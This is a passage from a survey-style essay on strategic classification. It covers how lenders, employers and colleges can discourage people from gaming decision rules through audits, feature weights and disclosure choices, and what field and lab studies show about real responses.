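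Some methods try to learn the effects from data. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a rule with unfair long-term effects below a limit that the user sets. According to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, such methods reweight past outcomes to estimate the effects another rule would have had. A lender can do this only if it has tracked people after past decisions, and if those decisions varied enough that it accepted some applicants like the ones it now wants to accept.

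The other large gap is that these models leave out gaming. In the lending models, a score changes only because of a decision and what follows it. The models in Liu, Wilson and colleagues and in Xie and Zhang let people respond to the rule, but only by really improving. Jabbari and Wang leave gaming to future work.

The running example, in which qualified people always repay and unqualified people always default, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a repaid loan improves a borrower's record by 1 unit and a default worsens it by 2, the same ratio as 75 points to 150. The table shows the total effect on 100 members of each group.

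| Threshold | Group A, no gaming | Group A, gaming | Group B, no gaming | Group B, gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +20 | +40 | +20 | +30 |
| 70 | +30 | +20 | +30 | +40 |
| 60 | +40 | 0 | +40 | +20 |

Without gaming, lowering the threshold to 60 is best for everyone, because the bank then lends to every qualified person and nobody else. When people can raise their scores, the same threshold lets in unqualified members of both groups, who default and damage their own records. Group B gains if the bank lowers its threshold from 80 to 70, but loses twice that gain if the bank lowers it again to 60. Group A, whose members can raise their scores further, loses at both steps. A bank that relied on a model without gaming would choose 60 and would conclude from the defaults that the people it had tried to help were poor risks.

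## The case for auditing, rewarding improvement and explaining the rule

The bank could safely lower its threshold to 60 if applicants no longer gained by gaming their scores. Raising the threshold can keep out people who game their scores, but much of the burden falls on qualified people. Some researchers therefore argue that institutions should rely more on other methods, such as checking applicants' claims, rewarding features that people can raise only by improving, and choosing how much of the rule to explain.

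### Making gaming a risk

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to the usual model. Their example is a lender that considers income, a credential and self-reported assets. An applicant can raise her income honestly or inflate it. She can earn the credential but not forge it, and she can fake the assets but not improve them. Acceptance is worth 1 to her and rejection 0. If the lender catches her faking, she ends up at −1, which is 2 worse than being accepted. This gives:

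price of faking = cost of faking + chance of detection × 2

| Route to acceptance | Price with 5% detection | Price with 40% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise income honestly | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Inflate income | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 |

She fakes her assets when the detection rate is 5% and earns the credential when it is 40%. Faking saves her 0.4 compared with the honest route, so she no longer gains from it once the expected penalty reaches 0.4, which takes a detection rate of only 20%.

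Audits could also solve the problem that no single threshold suits both group A and group B. Suppose the bank keeps its threshold at 60 and catches half of the people who game their scores, with the same penalty. The expected penalty is 1, as much as the loan is worth, so nobody in either group games. The bank makes no mistakes, and the social burden is zero in both groups.

Deterring faking leads people to improve only if improving is worth the cost to them. If the credential's cost to a member of group B is 1.2, she won't earn it at any detection rate. At 30% detection she still fakes her assets, although a member of group A would already have switched to the credential. Above 40%, faking isn't worthwhile for her either, so she does neither and the lender rejects her. The lender's decisions may then be accurate in both groups, but only group A has become better qualified.

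### Why a fakeable feature can stay in the rule

Suppose 40% of a lender's applicants are qualified, and all of them truthfully give the highest possible answer to a question about assets. The true answer for the other 60% is the lowest one, but they can claim the highest at a cost of 0.2. Without audits, everyone gives the highest answer, so the lender can't use it to tell who is qualified. It can't set a stricter requirement, because there is no higher answer. Its best choice is to reject everybody, which is correct 60% of the time.

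The next table shows what happens if the lender uses the answer and audits it, assuming that audits flag honest applicants at a tenth of the rate at which they catch fakes.

| Detection rate | Unqualified applicants | Qualified applicants wrongly flagged | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | All fake and get in | 0% | 40% |
| 20% | All fake; a fifth are caught | 2% | 51.2% |
| 40% | None fake | 4% | 98.4% |
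| 80% | None fake | 8% | 96.8% |

At a 40% audit rate, the question becomes informative again, and the lender can keep it. Auditing more than that deters nobody else and only flags more honest people. If false flags are common and the penalty is severe, qualified people eventually stop applying. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, under these conditions, accuracy peaks at the audit rate just high enough to deter gaming.

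The gain from auditing cannot exceed the value of the information in the features that applicants can fake, so a feature that provides little information may not be worth checking. Auditing also adds little accuracy if the scale has no upper limit, because the lender can separate applicants by raising its threshold. However, qualified people then have to move further up the scale to meet it.

When people differ in how much they would lose by being caught, the best uniform audit rate deters those with the most to lose but usually leaves some gaming by the rest. Choosing what to audit can also be difficult. An applicant who can fake either her income or her assets will stop only if a lender checks both. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that allocating a fixed budget of checks to deter as much gaming as possible is NP-hard when people have such overlapping options. The problem can be solved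 efficiently if the lender can instead buy as many checks as it likes at a constant price.

### Who bears false accusations

Applicants respond to the detection rate multiplied by what they would lose if caught. A 40% detection rate with a loss of 2 therefore deters as much gaming as an 8% rate with a loss of 10. If audits flag honest people at a tenth of those rates, 4% of them lose 2 under the first policy and 0.8% lose 10 under the second, so the average loss per honest person is 0.08 under both.

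A lender that does not bear the harm of false accusations will prefer the second policy, because it pays for fewer checks and turns away fewer good customers. But one person losing 10 may do more harm than five people losing 2 each. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that if harm grows faster than the penalty, society does better with more detection and a milder penalty than the lender would choose. In their main example, the best penalty for society doesn't depend on how profitable faking is, so if faking becomes more profitable, the institution should check more often and keep the penalty the same.

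False accusations can also bring back the gap between groups. In the bank's case, a 50% detection rate would flag 5% of qualified people, at an average loss of 0.1. That is less than the burden at a threshold of 80, which is 0.25 for group A and 0.50 for group B. But if the audits flagged honest members of group B three times as often, perhaps because their income is irregular and harder to document, their average loss would be 0.3. That is more than their burden of 0.125 at a threshold of 70 with no audits. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti cite research on racial disparities in tax audits, but they model everyone as having the same risk of a false flag and don't include appeals. A lender would need to measure false flags in each group before concluding that audits are fairer than a higher threshold.

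### Which efforts a rule can reward

An institution can also discourage gaming through its choice of features and weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan work out which kinds of effort a rule can reward when it depends only on visible results. In their example, a teacher sees a test mark and a homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark only, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework mark only.

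If only the test counted, students would gain the most by cheating. If both marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 to the average, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. So students study, even though studying is not the fastest way to raise either mark.

No weights would work if cheating and copying added 5. A student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and have 12 minutes left to raise them further. With these three activities, the teacher can get students to devote all their effort to studying only if:

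(test gain from studying ÷ test gain from cheating) + (homework gain from studying ÷ homework gain from copying) ≥ 1

The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 4/5 in the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that a rule can reward a given effort exactly when people can't replace it with a mix of efforts that takes less time and does at least as well on every feature. If some rule that never penalises better features can reward that effort, so can a weighted sum of the features, and an efficient algorithm finds the weights.

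Audits can help here too. If supervision cut the gain from cheating and copying from 5 to 3, the teacher could again reward studying. But a student with nowhere quiet to work might gain only 1 on each mark from an hour of studying. The sum for her would be 2/3 even when cheating and copying add 3, so the weights that lead her classmates to study would lead her to cheat or copy. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this approach to people who work only hard enough to be fairly confident of passing, and who may not fully know the rule or how one feature affects another.

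### When a higher threshold leads people to improve

Raising the threshold can encourage people to improve if improving raises their scores more than gaming does. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, study people who can game, improve or do nothing. In their model, improving is harder than gaming but tends to raise the score more, and the results of both are uncertain.

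In a version without the uncertainty, suppose gaming costs 0.2 and adds 10 points, while improving costs 0.3, adds 30 points and makes a person qualified. Scores are spread evenly from 40 to 100, and people who start at 60 or above are already qualified.

| Original score | Threshold of 60 | Threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | Improve, accepted | Improve, accepted |
| 50–59 | Game, accepted | Improve, accepted |
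| 60–69 | Accepted at no cost | Game, accepted |
| 70–100 | Accepted at no cost | Accepted at no cost |

The higher threshold stops unqualified people from gaming their way in, so they all improve. It also forces a quarter of the originally qualified people to game their way in, at a cost of 0.2 each. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that an institution that anticipates people's responses raises its threshold in this way, under fairly restrictive conditions on scores, costs and gains. Where improvement is too costly, the higher threshold reduces gaming by unqualified people but leads no one to improve.

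This result differs from the earlier example, in which a threshold of 60 led group A to improve and a threshold of 80 did not, because the costs are different. In that example, every extra point of improvement cost the same, so a higher threshold made improvement less worthwhile. Here, improvement has a fixed cost and takes people well past either threshold. Raising the threshold is therefore better advice for a qualification that people either earn or don't, such as a professional licence, than for a skill they build up gradually.

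Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also ran simulations based on FICO credit data. In both groups they compared, an institution that anticipated people's responses induced more improvement among unqualified people than one that didn't. Its threshold was not always higher. When few people in a group were qualified to begin with, its threshold was lower than the other institution's, and more of the qualified people got in without any effort.

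The size of these effects depends on how much improvement raises a score. The researchers cite evidence that genuine steps, such as taking out a credit-builder loan, typically add 45 to 85 points, or 8% to 15% of the range from 300 to 850. In the simulation, where scores run from 0 to 1, improving adds 0.45 to 0.85 for unqualified people, or 45% to 85% of the scale. Gaming adds less, 0.07 to 0.45, but this is also a far larger share of the scale than the 7 to 45 points in the evidence they cite. Real borrowers far below a threshold would find it much harder to reach in one step than the simulated ones do.

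Fairness constraints can weaken the incentive to improve, as Xie and Zhang also found for demographic parity. If an institution equalises acceptance by lowering the disadvantaged group's threshold, some members who would otherwise have improved can be accepted by gaming instead. In the simulations, when the institution ignored people's responses, fewer Black borrowers were qualified with a fairness constraint than without one. When it anticipated their responses, it could achieve demographic parity by lowering the threshold much less, and more Black borrowers became qualified. The simulations assume that improving is equally difficult for every group, so they do not show whether this would hold for a group like B.

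### Fairness in the effort a rule encourages

Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, propose constraining these incentives directly. An outside party, such as a regulator, decides which features are worth improving and how to measure the difference between groups in the effort they put into improving them. The institution then considers only rules that keep this difference below a limit, and chooses the one that is most accurate or that most improves people's real quality.

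Suppose education is the only such feature, and the cost of effort is proportional to its square and twice as high for group B as for group A. If the rule gives education a weight of 1, group A puts in 1 unit of effort and group B puts in 0.5. The institution can reduce this difference from 0.5 to 0.2 by cutting the weight to 0.4, since group A then puts in 0.4 and group B 0.2. The rule is fairer by this measure, but both groups study less. With several features, the institution can instead shift weight towards those that both groups can improve at similar cost.

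The regulator could also limit only the advantaged group's lead and allow the other group to get ahead. That makes the best rule much harder to compute, so Efthymiou and colleagues search a simpler set of rules that all meet the requirement and calculate how much performance could be lost by searching only that set. Limiting only the advantaged group's lead doesn't prevent the outcome in the example, where group A is ahead.

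In tests on census income data, Efthymiou and colleagues treated education, occupation and type of employer as the features worth improving. They divided people by age, country or education. The fairness constraint reduced accuracy most, and for the widest range of limits, when they divided people by education. They conclude that fairness reduces an institution's accuracy most when the groups already differ in the features it wants people to improve. A regulator may also have most reason to intervene in those cases.

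### Learning the rule from other people

In the examples so far, almost everyone has known what the rule rewards. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that people infer this from the results of others in their own group. If nobody in a group has ever had a mortgage, its members can't learn from each other how mortgages affect the score.

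An institution that wants people to improve may therefore do best to emphasise features that everyone understands. In one example, real quality depends on three features with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Each of two groups can learn about the third feature and one of the first two. If the institution uses the true weights, the groups' average improvements total about 1.11. If it weights all three features equally, at the same overall scale, the total rises to about 1.15, because both groups respond to the third feature.

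But a rule that maximises total improvement can make one group worse. In another example, real quality depends only on a second feature, but one group can learn only about the first. The rule that maximises total improvement penalises the first feature, because that leads the other group to improve a great deal. The less informed group responds by lowering its first feature, and because the effort of changing one feature depends on the other, the easiest way to do this also lowers the second. Its real quality falls, although the other group gains about 13 times as much as this group loses.

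Bechavod and colleagues prove that this can't happen if one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, as they are for groups A and B. It also can't happen if everybody knows the rule and the institution uses the true weights. So a lender that cares mainly about accuracy but would also like better applicants has a reason to publish its rule.

Unequal knowledge can still leave one group improving more than another. In tests that gave everyone the same costs, the gap in improvement on Taiwanese credit data was 0.34 between age groups but only 0.05 between education groups. The researchers inferred what each group could know from the features on which its members varied most, rather than asking people what they believed about the rule.

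### Whether to reveal only part of the rule

Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, ask how much an institution should reveal about its decision rule when one group finds it harder to adapt. Everyone in their model sees the rule's weights with some random error. This is similar to a credit bureau publishing rough weights but not the full formula.

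Suppose the rule gives a single feature a weight of 1, and the burden of effort again rises with its square, twice as steeply for group B. Before the bank reveals anything, people think the weight is around 1, with a standard deviation of 1. If the bank publishes a noisy figure whose error has the same standard deviation, they average that figure with their earlier estimate.

| What the bank reveals | Group A's average net gain | Group B's average net gain | Gap |
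|---|---|---|---|
| The exact weight | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A blurred weight | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The gap is smallest at moderate levels of blurring because people trust the blurred figure enough to act on its errors. Members of group A adapt more readily, so they waste more effort when they misread the rule. With no information, people rely on their initial beliefs, which here are right on average. Avasarala and colleagues prove that the gap follows this pattern when people are unsure enough of those beliefs. If people treat the blurred figure as accurate, more blurring keeps shrinking group A's lead and eventually reverses it.

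The table also illustrates the main objection to withholding information, which is that partial disclosure narrows the gap only by leaving both groups worse off. The same happens with the paper's illustrative values for people who take the figure at face value. The gap closes, but each group gains only about 0.03 on average, compared with 0.38 and 0.17 under full disclosure. Avasarala and colleagues acknowledge that both groups would gain most from full information. Someone who judges a rule by how the worse-off group fares would therefore publish the rule in full.

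Partial disclosure may not narrow the gap if the disadvantaged group also starts with less knowledge. But when its members know only part of what the other group knows, revealing more reduces the difference in how much the groups raise their scores. This difference in knowledge may be common, since wealthier applicants can pay advisers.

These models also leave out some reasons to explain a decision. An applicant who knows the rule can tell whether the lender applied it correctly, and an honest applicant accused of faking needs to know which claim the lender doubted. Fear of gaming is a weaker reason for secrecy if the lender audits. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, applicants know the detection rate in advance. A hidden audit deters less gaming if applicants underestimate their chance of being caught.

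## What studies of real behaviour say about the disagreements

How real applicants behave partly determines whether an institution should publish its rule, raise its threshold or help one group to adapt. Most results so far come from proofs or from simulations that compute each applicant's best response, but a few researchers have studied people. Their findings bear on three disputed assumptions: that people respond much as the models predict, that adapting is harder for disadvantaged groups, and that how hard it is changes with the rule.

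### When people can see the rule

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, describe what they believe was the first trial of a robust rule on real people. In Nairobi, 1,557 smartphone owners installed an app that recorded their calls, texts and other phone use, as Kenyan lending apps do to decide whom to lend to. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash instead.

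In some weeks, participants earned or lost a randomly chosen amount for each instance of one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. This showed how readily people changed each behaviour. In later weeks, the app offered people more money, up to 1,000 shillings, the more closely their phone use resembled that of a high earner or of someone with another chosen trait.

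In the researchers' model, a person who gets β cents for each extra action changes her behaviour by β ÷ c, where c measures how quickly further changes become a burden. Texts are easy to change, so their c is 0.035. The standard rule for spotting high earners, which the researchers trained as if nobody would respond to it, deducts 0.395 cents for each text sent. The model predicts that people who know this will send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducts only 0.107 cents, so the predicted drop is about 3 texts. Its reward for outgoing calls, which are harder to change, is nearly as large as the standard rule's.

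In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out that predictions would not suffer if everyone found it equally easy to change their behaviour. The institution could allow for the shift, much as the bank did with group A, although people would still have gone to the trouble of changing. Predictions get worse because some people change more than others.

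The researchers randomly assigned participants to the standard or the robust rule and either showed them the formula or hid it. The table gives the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what people received and what they should have received for their real traits.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Model's forecast with the formula shown | $7.78 | $4.02 |

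When people could see the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Compared with keeping the standard rule secret, publishing it increased error by 23%, while publishing the robust rule instead increased error by 9%. This supports Hardt and colleagues' claim that a rule can be both public and reasonably accurate. For income alone, however, the difference between the two published rules could be due to chance.

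The theory does less well in the bottom row. The model predicted that publishing the standard rule would roughly double the rule's error, but real people increased the error far less. An institution that used such a forecast to set its threshold would be guarding against gaming that mostly didn't happen, and qualified people would bear the burden. Jagadeesan and colleagues made the same criticism of models that assume perfect responses.

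People did respond, though often weakly. Those who saw the formula changed their behaviour in the direction it rewarded in 75% of the researchers' comparisons, against 39% for those who had to guess, but few of these changes were individually statistically significant. Averages can also obscure a few people who go to great lengths to game the system. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a fraudster who spent months working out a lender's algorithm with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

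The experiment also gives evidence on how precisely an institution must know people's costs. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) compare the measured costs with guesses by 13 experts and 158 online workers. The measured costs varied by a factor of about 100 across the seven behaviours used in the rules for income and intelligence, while the guesses varied by a factor of less than 2. In a simulation based on the measured costs, an income rule built from the guesses still achieved about four fifths of the robust rule's improvement, but a similar rule for intelligence achieved none.

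Björkegren and colleagues suggest that a robust rule may not need precise estimates of the costs of gaming if it avoids relying on the behaviours that are easiest to game. This agrees more with the spam experiment than with the theorem in which a tiny error in the costs ruins a rule. The theorem describes an extreme population, unlike the phone users in Nairobi whom they studied.

### When people misread the rule

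People who are shown a rule may still be unable to work out the best response to it. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 Americans to advise a relative who was applying to college. A bar chart showed how much weight an AI system gave to each part of the application. Participants had 10 hours to divide between the parts. The first four hours on any part added 5 points each, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1 each.

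| What the chart showed | Found the best answer | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 21 | 6 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 14 | 11 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 5 | 19 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 1 | 23 |

When the two parts had unequal weights, the best choice was to spend 8 hours on the résumé and 2 on the cover letter. This is best only if the résumé counts more than twice as much as the letter. Someone who thought it counted more, but less than twice as much, would do best to spend 6 hours on the résumé and 4 on the letter. Participants spent an average of 5.9 hours on the résumé, so many seem to have underestimated how unequal the weights were.

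Ebrahimi and colleagues describe the mistake with a formula from behavioural economics in which people shrink large weights and inflate small ones. They estimate that the distortion was at least as strong as reading weights of 70% and 30% as roughly 60% and 40%. But this does not explain all of the participants' behaviour. With four unequal parts, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the LinkedIn profile, although any time spent there was wasted. Some may have disliked leaving a part untouched.

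Such mistakes can hurt qualified people. Suppose a lender weights one score at 70% and another at 30%, and requires a total of 67. A qualified applicant has 60 on both. She thinks they count equally, so she adds 14 points to the second score, which is easier to raise, and expects a total of 67. Her real total is 64.2, and the lender rejects her. Social burden would not include her wasted effort.

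Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that an institution can lose when people game its rule badly, if their mistakes cause more qualified than unqualified people to fall short. Even an institution that knows about these mistakes and adjusts its rule can do worse than it would with perfectly rational applicants.

The user study is small, and its participants were paid by the hour to advise an imaginary relative. Real applicants have more at stake and more time, and some have advisers. Still, the results give reason to doubt that publishing exact weights is enough to let everyone respond well. They support using rules with few features, or telling applicants which step would help them most.

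### When people have to guess

Many institutions tell applicants only that software will assess their application. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) finds that this alone changes how people present themselves. Its 12 studies, with 13,342 participants, tested whether people describe themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to judge them.

In a separate pilot on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, the researchers advertised two identical event-planning jobs, one with applications to be assessed by an AI and the other by a person. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The average rating was 4.41 among those told to expect an AI and 4.02 among those told to expect a person. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but controlled experiments gave similar results. In one, 1,138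 people described how they approach tasks, then did so again at least four days later. Those whose assessor changed from a person to an AI gave more analytical answers the second time, and those whose assessor changed from an AI to a person gave less analytical ones.

People seem to do this because they believe AI gives more weight to analysis than to intuition. In another experiment, participants rated the emphasis on analytical qualities at 5.79 out of 7 for an AI and 4.19 for a human. Goergen and colleagues note that the belief may be wrong. If it is, applicants are responding to a rule the institution never set.

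The Upwork average differed by only less than half a point. Writing a 7 instead of a 4 takes no effort, so a perfectly calculating applicant who was sure that the AI rewarded analysis would always write 7. Honesty, uncertainty or fear of being caught evidently restrains people even where the models would include no deterrent to gaming.

Goergen and colleagues point to laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City that require organisations to disclose their use of AI assessment. If an organisation discloses only that it uses AI, it prompts people to adapt without telling them how. The finding weakens the case for partial disclosure, though it doesn't show that full disclosure would produce better decisions.

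Most of the models assume a published threshold that people either meet or miss, but none of these studies involved one. A lender could find out how people respond to such a threshold by announcing different ones at random in different branches and recording applicants' scores before and after. Perfect responses would produce the gap and spike that Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for in credit data. If people misjudged the rule, their scores would be spread around the threshold, and some qualified applicants would stop short of it.

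### Who finds it harder to adapt

The argument for subsidies and separate thresholds assumes that disadvantaged groups find it harder to adapt. In the Kenyan experiment, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their phone use as someone at the 10th, which is the same ratio as between groups A and B in the running example.

But those differences were mostly between individuals. Björkegren and colleagues focused on self-reported technical skill because it explained more of the variation than the other characteristics they tried, yet people with advanced skills found it only about 9% easier to adapt. If group B's costs were 9% higher than group A's instead of twice as high, the social gap at a threshold of 80 would be about 0.02 instead of 0.25. A separate threshold for each group would then do little to reduce inequality, because most of it would be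 within the groups.

This study is weak evidence about loans or college places, because technical skill is not the same as wealth or race, and sending fewer texts doesn't take money the way hiring a tutor does. Every participant owned a smartphone and could travel to a research centre in Nairobi, so the sample excluded many of the poorest Kenyans.

In a sample of 1,166 people chosen to represent the American population, Goergen and colleagues found that the shift towards analytical answers under AI assessment was stronger among younger people. It also appeared to be stronger among the unemployed than among people with jobs, although that difference was only marginally significant. The study measured how much people changed their answers, but not how much of a burden this was. People may adapt more because it is easier for them or because they need the job more.

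An institution may also benefit when some people can adapt to its rule more easily than others. Björkegren and colleagues show in a simulation that gaming can make predictions more accurate if the people an institution wants to reward find it easiest to adapt. Their robust method then puts more weight on the behaviours that people manipulate. A lender would have the same incentive if its most reliable borrowers could also afford advisers. Its rule would be more accurate, but reliable borrowers without advisers would find it harder to get a loan.

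To find out whether gaining points is a greater burden for one group, researchers could pay applicants from both groups the same randomly chosen amount for each point they gain. In the Kenyan model, people stop when the next point is more trouble than the payment is worth. If the same payment led group A to add 10 points and group B to add 5, each further point would be twice as burdensome for group B. The researchers would also have to check that both groups knew how to gain points, since a group that didn't know how would also gain fewer.

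### Unequal access to language models

Language models reduce the effort of writing a job application. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studies job seekers who use these models to improve their résumés. Some applicants have access to better models or know more about using them, so an employer may choose them over equally qualified people.

The proposed remedy is for the employer to run every submitted résumé through its own language model and consider both versions, which gives each applicant two chances to pass the screen. Suppose a qualified applicant has a 50% chance of passing if she uses a strong model and a 10% chance if she uses none. If the employer's rewrite has a separate 50% chance of passing in either case, those chances rise to 75% and 55%. The gap falls from 40 percentage points to 20, and each further rewrite would halve it again.

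Cohen and colleagues prove that a second ticket improves both accuracy and fairness when the employer accepts as many qualified people as it can without accepting anyone unqualified. With enough tickets, the decision no longer depends on which group's tools an applicant used. But if unqualified people sometimes pass the screen, every rewrite gives them another chance too, and the employer may have to raise its standard.

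Unlike a higher threshold, this remedy requires no extra work from applicants, because the employer rewrites their résumés. It equalises the quality of the writing, but applicants still differ in how hard it is for them to get a degree or work experience. The researchers tested it on real résumés with screening software, so the test does not show how applicants would respond if employers adopted it.

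The choice of model may matter as well as its quality. *AI Self Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* examines how language models tend to favour text they wrote. An employer that screens résumés with such a model could favour applicants who happen to use the same one. Rewriting every résumé with the employer's model might reduce that advantage, since everyone would then have a version in the favoured style.

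A field trial could measure both effects. Researchers would randomly give some applicants a strong model and train them to use it, then compare how much this raised the chances of qualified people in each group. Unequal access would be the main problem if the gap between groups closed, but if it remained, the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in the experience applicants had to describe.

### Whether a rule changes the cost of adapting

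Planning for next year's costs makes sense only if this year's rule affects them. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (Sommer et al., 2025) explains how it could. A rule creates demand for goods and services that help people gain acceptance, and suppliers set prices in response. Each applicant's cost then depends on how many others want the same help. The institution has to work out these prices while it trains its rule, because they change whenever the rule does.

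Suppose group A has 100 members, who can improve their totals only by buying test points, and tutors can supply 200 points a year. If the test counts in full, the market price is 0.05 per point, and people can add up to 20 points.

The bank then halves the test's weight to discourage gaming. At the old price, people could add only 10 points to their totals, and they would buy only half of what the tutors can supply. The tutors therefore lower their price to about 0.035, which lets people add 14 points. The lower price cancels about two fifths of the effect the bank wanted. If some tutors later leave the business, the price will rise again and gaming will become harder.

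The price of test preparation fell after colleges stopped requiring test scores, which fits the first part of this story. But colleges made the change during a pandemic that also disrupted teaching and family finances, so we cannot attribute the fall to the rule change alone. The cost to an applicant of getting into college also depends on more than the hourly price of tutoring. It depends on how much an hour raises a score, how much the score counts, and what families spend on essays and activities instead.

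The study of Freelancer.com gives clearer evidence that the cost of adapting can change quickly, but in that case the arrival of language models caused the change. This supports the view that an institution should keep its estimate of costs up to date. It doesn't show that the institution can influence those costs by choosing a different rule.

Costs can also fall as people learn. Björkegren and colleagues expected participants to find easier ways to change their phone use over time. To imitate this, they held focus groups to identify the most effective methods and discussed ways of changing behaviour with participants at the start. Their estimates are therefore meant to approximate the costs people would face after some practice, and they do not show how costs change while a rule stays in force.

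The admissions simulation was built on an assumed link between rules and costs, which a real study would need to measure. Universities that drop or restore a test requirement in different years could provide the data. Researchers would compare families near those universities with families near universities that made no change, recording prices, hours of preparation and points gained per hour. They would need separate results for richer and poorer families, because a price cut is worth little to people who still can't afford the service.

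### Burden over several rounds

None of these studies measured social burden by group over several rounds of a rule in real use. The Kenyan experiment comes closest, because it measured costs and tested rules on the same population over many weeks. But it paid people on a sliding scale, so there was no threshold for qualified people to reach.

Its figures allow a rough calculation of effort. In the model, changing a behaviour costs half of c times the square of the change. Added up over the behaviours in the income rule, this comes to about 2.7 cents a week for a participant without advanced technical skills who responds fully to the standard rule, and 0.6 cents under the robust rule. A robust rule can therefore reduce people's effort if its robustness comes from changing the weights instead of raising a threshold. Levanon and Rosenfeld reached a similar conclusion from simulated responses.

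People may still have lost out in another way. When participants could see the formula, they were paid an average of $3.54 under the robust rules and $3.96 under the standard ones. Some of the difference may be money that the standard rules paid to people who gamed them. The main results pool all participants, so they do not show how much of the difference was lost by people who really had the trait the rule was meant to reward.

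The experiment also provides little evidence about repeated rounds, because the researchers deliberately limited what participants could learn from week to week. Once participants had seen the formula for a trait, they were never given a hidden rule for the same trait. Björkegren and colleagues did simulate repeated retraining using the measured costs. A standard rule refitted to each round's behaviour became about as accurate as the robust rule after four rounds, then got worse. When predicting intelligence, it ended up less accurate than before any retraining.

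A lender could adapt the Kenyan method to measure burden directly. It would randomly vary the reward for each behaviour to estimate what changing that behaviour costs each group, then calculate the minimum cost for qualified members of each group to be accepted. It would repeat this every year. It would also have to lend to some applicants it would normally reject, to learn who was qualified.

Most people do not apply for a loan every week, so Björkegren and colleagues checked whether one observation per person would be enough. They repeatedly drew one random week for each participant and estimated the costs again. Averaged over many draws, the costs of the different behaviours were almost the same as before. But the difference in costs between people with and without advanced technical skills reversed direction on average and varied enormously from one draw to the next. To compare the burden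 on different groups, a lender would need far more people than the Kenyan study had, or several observations of each person.
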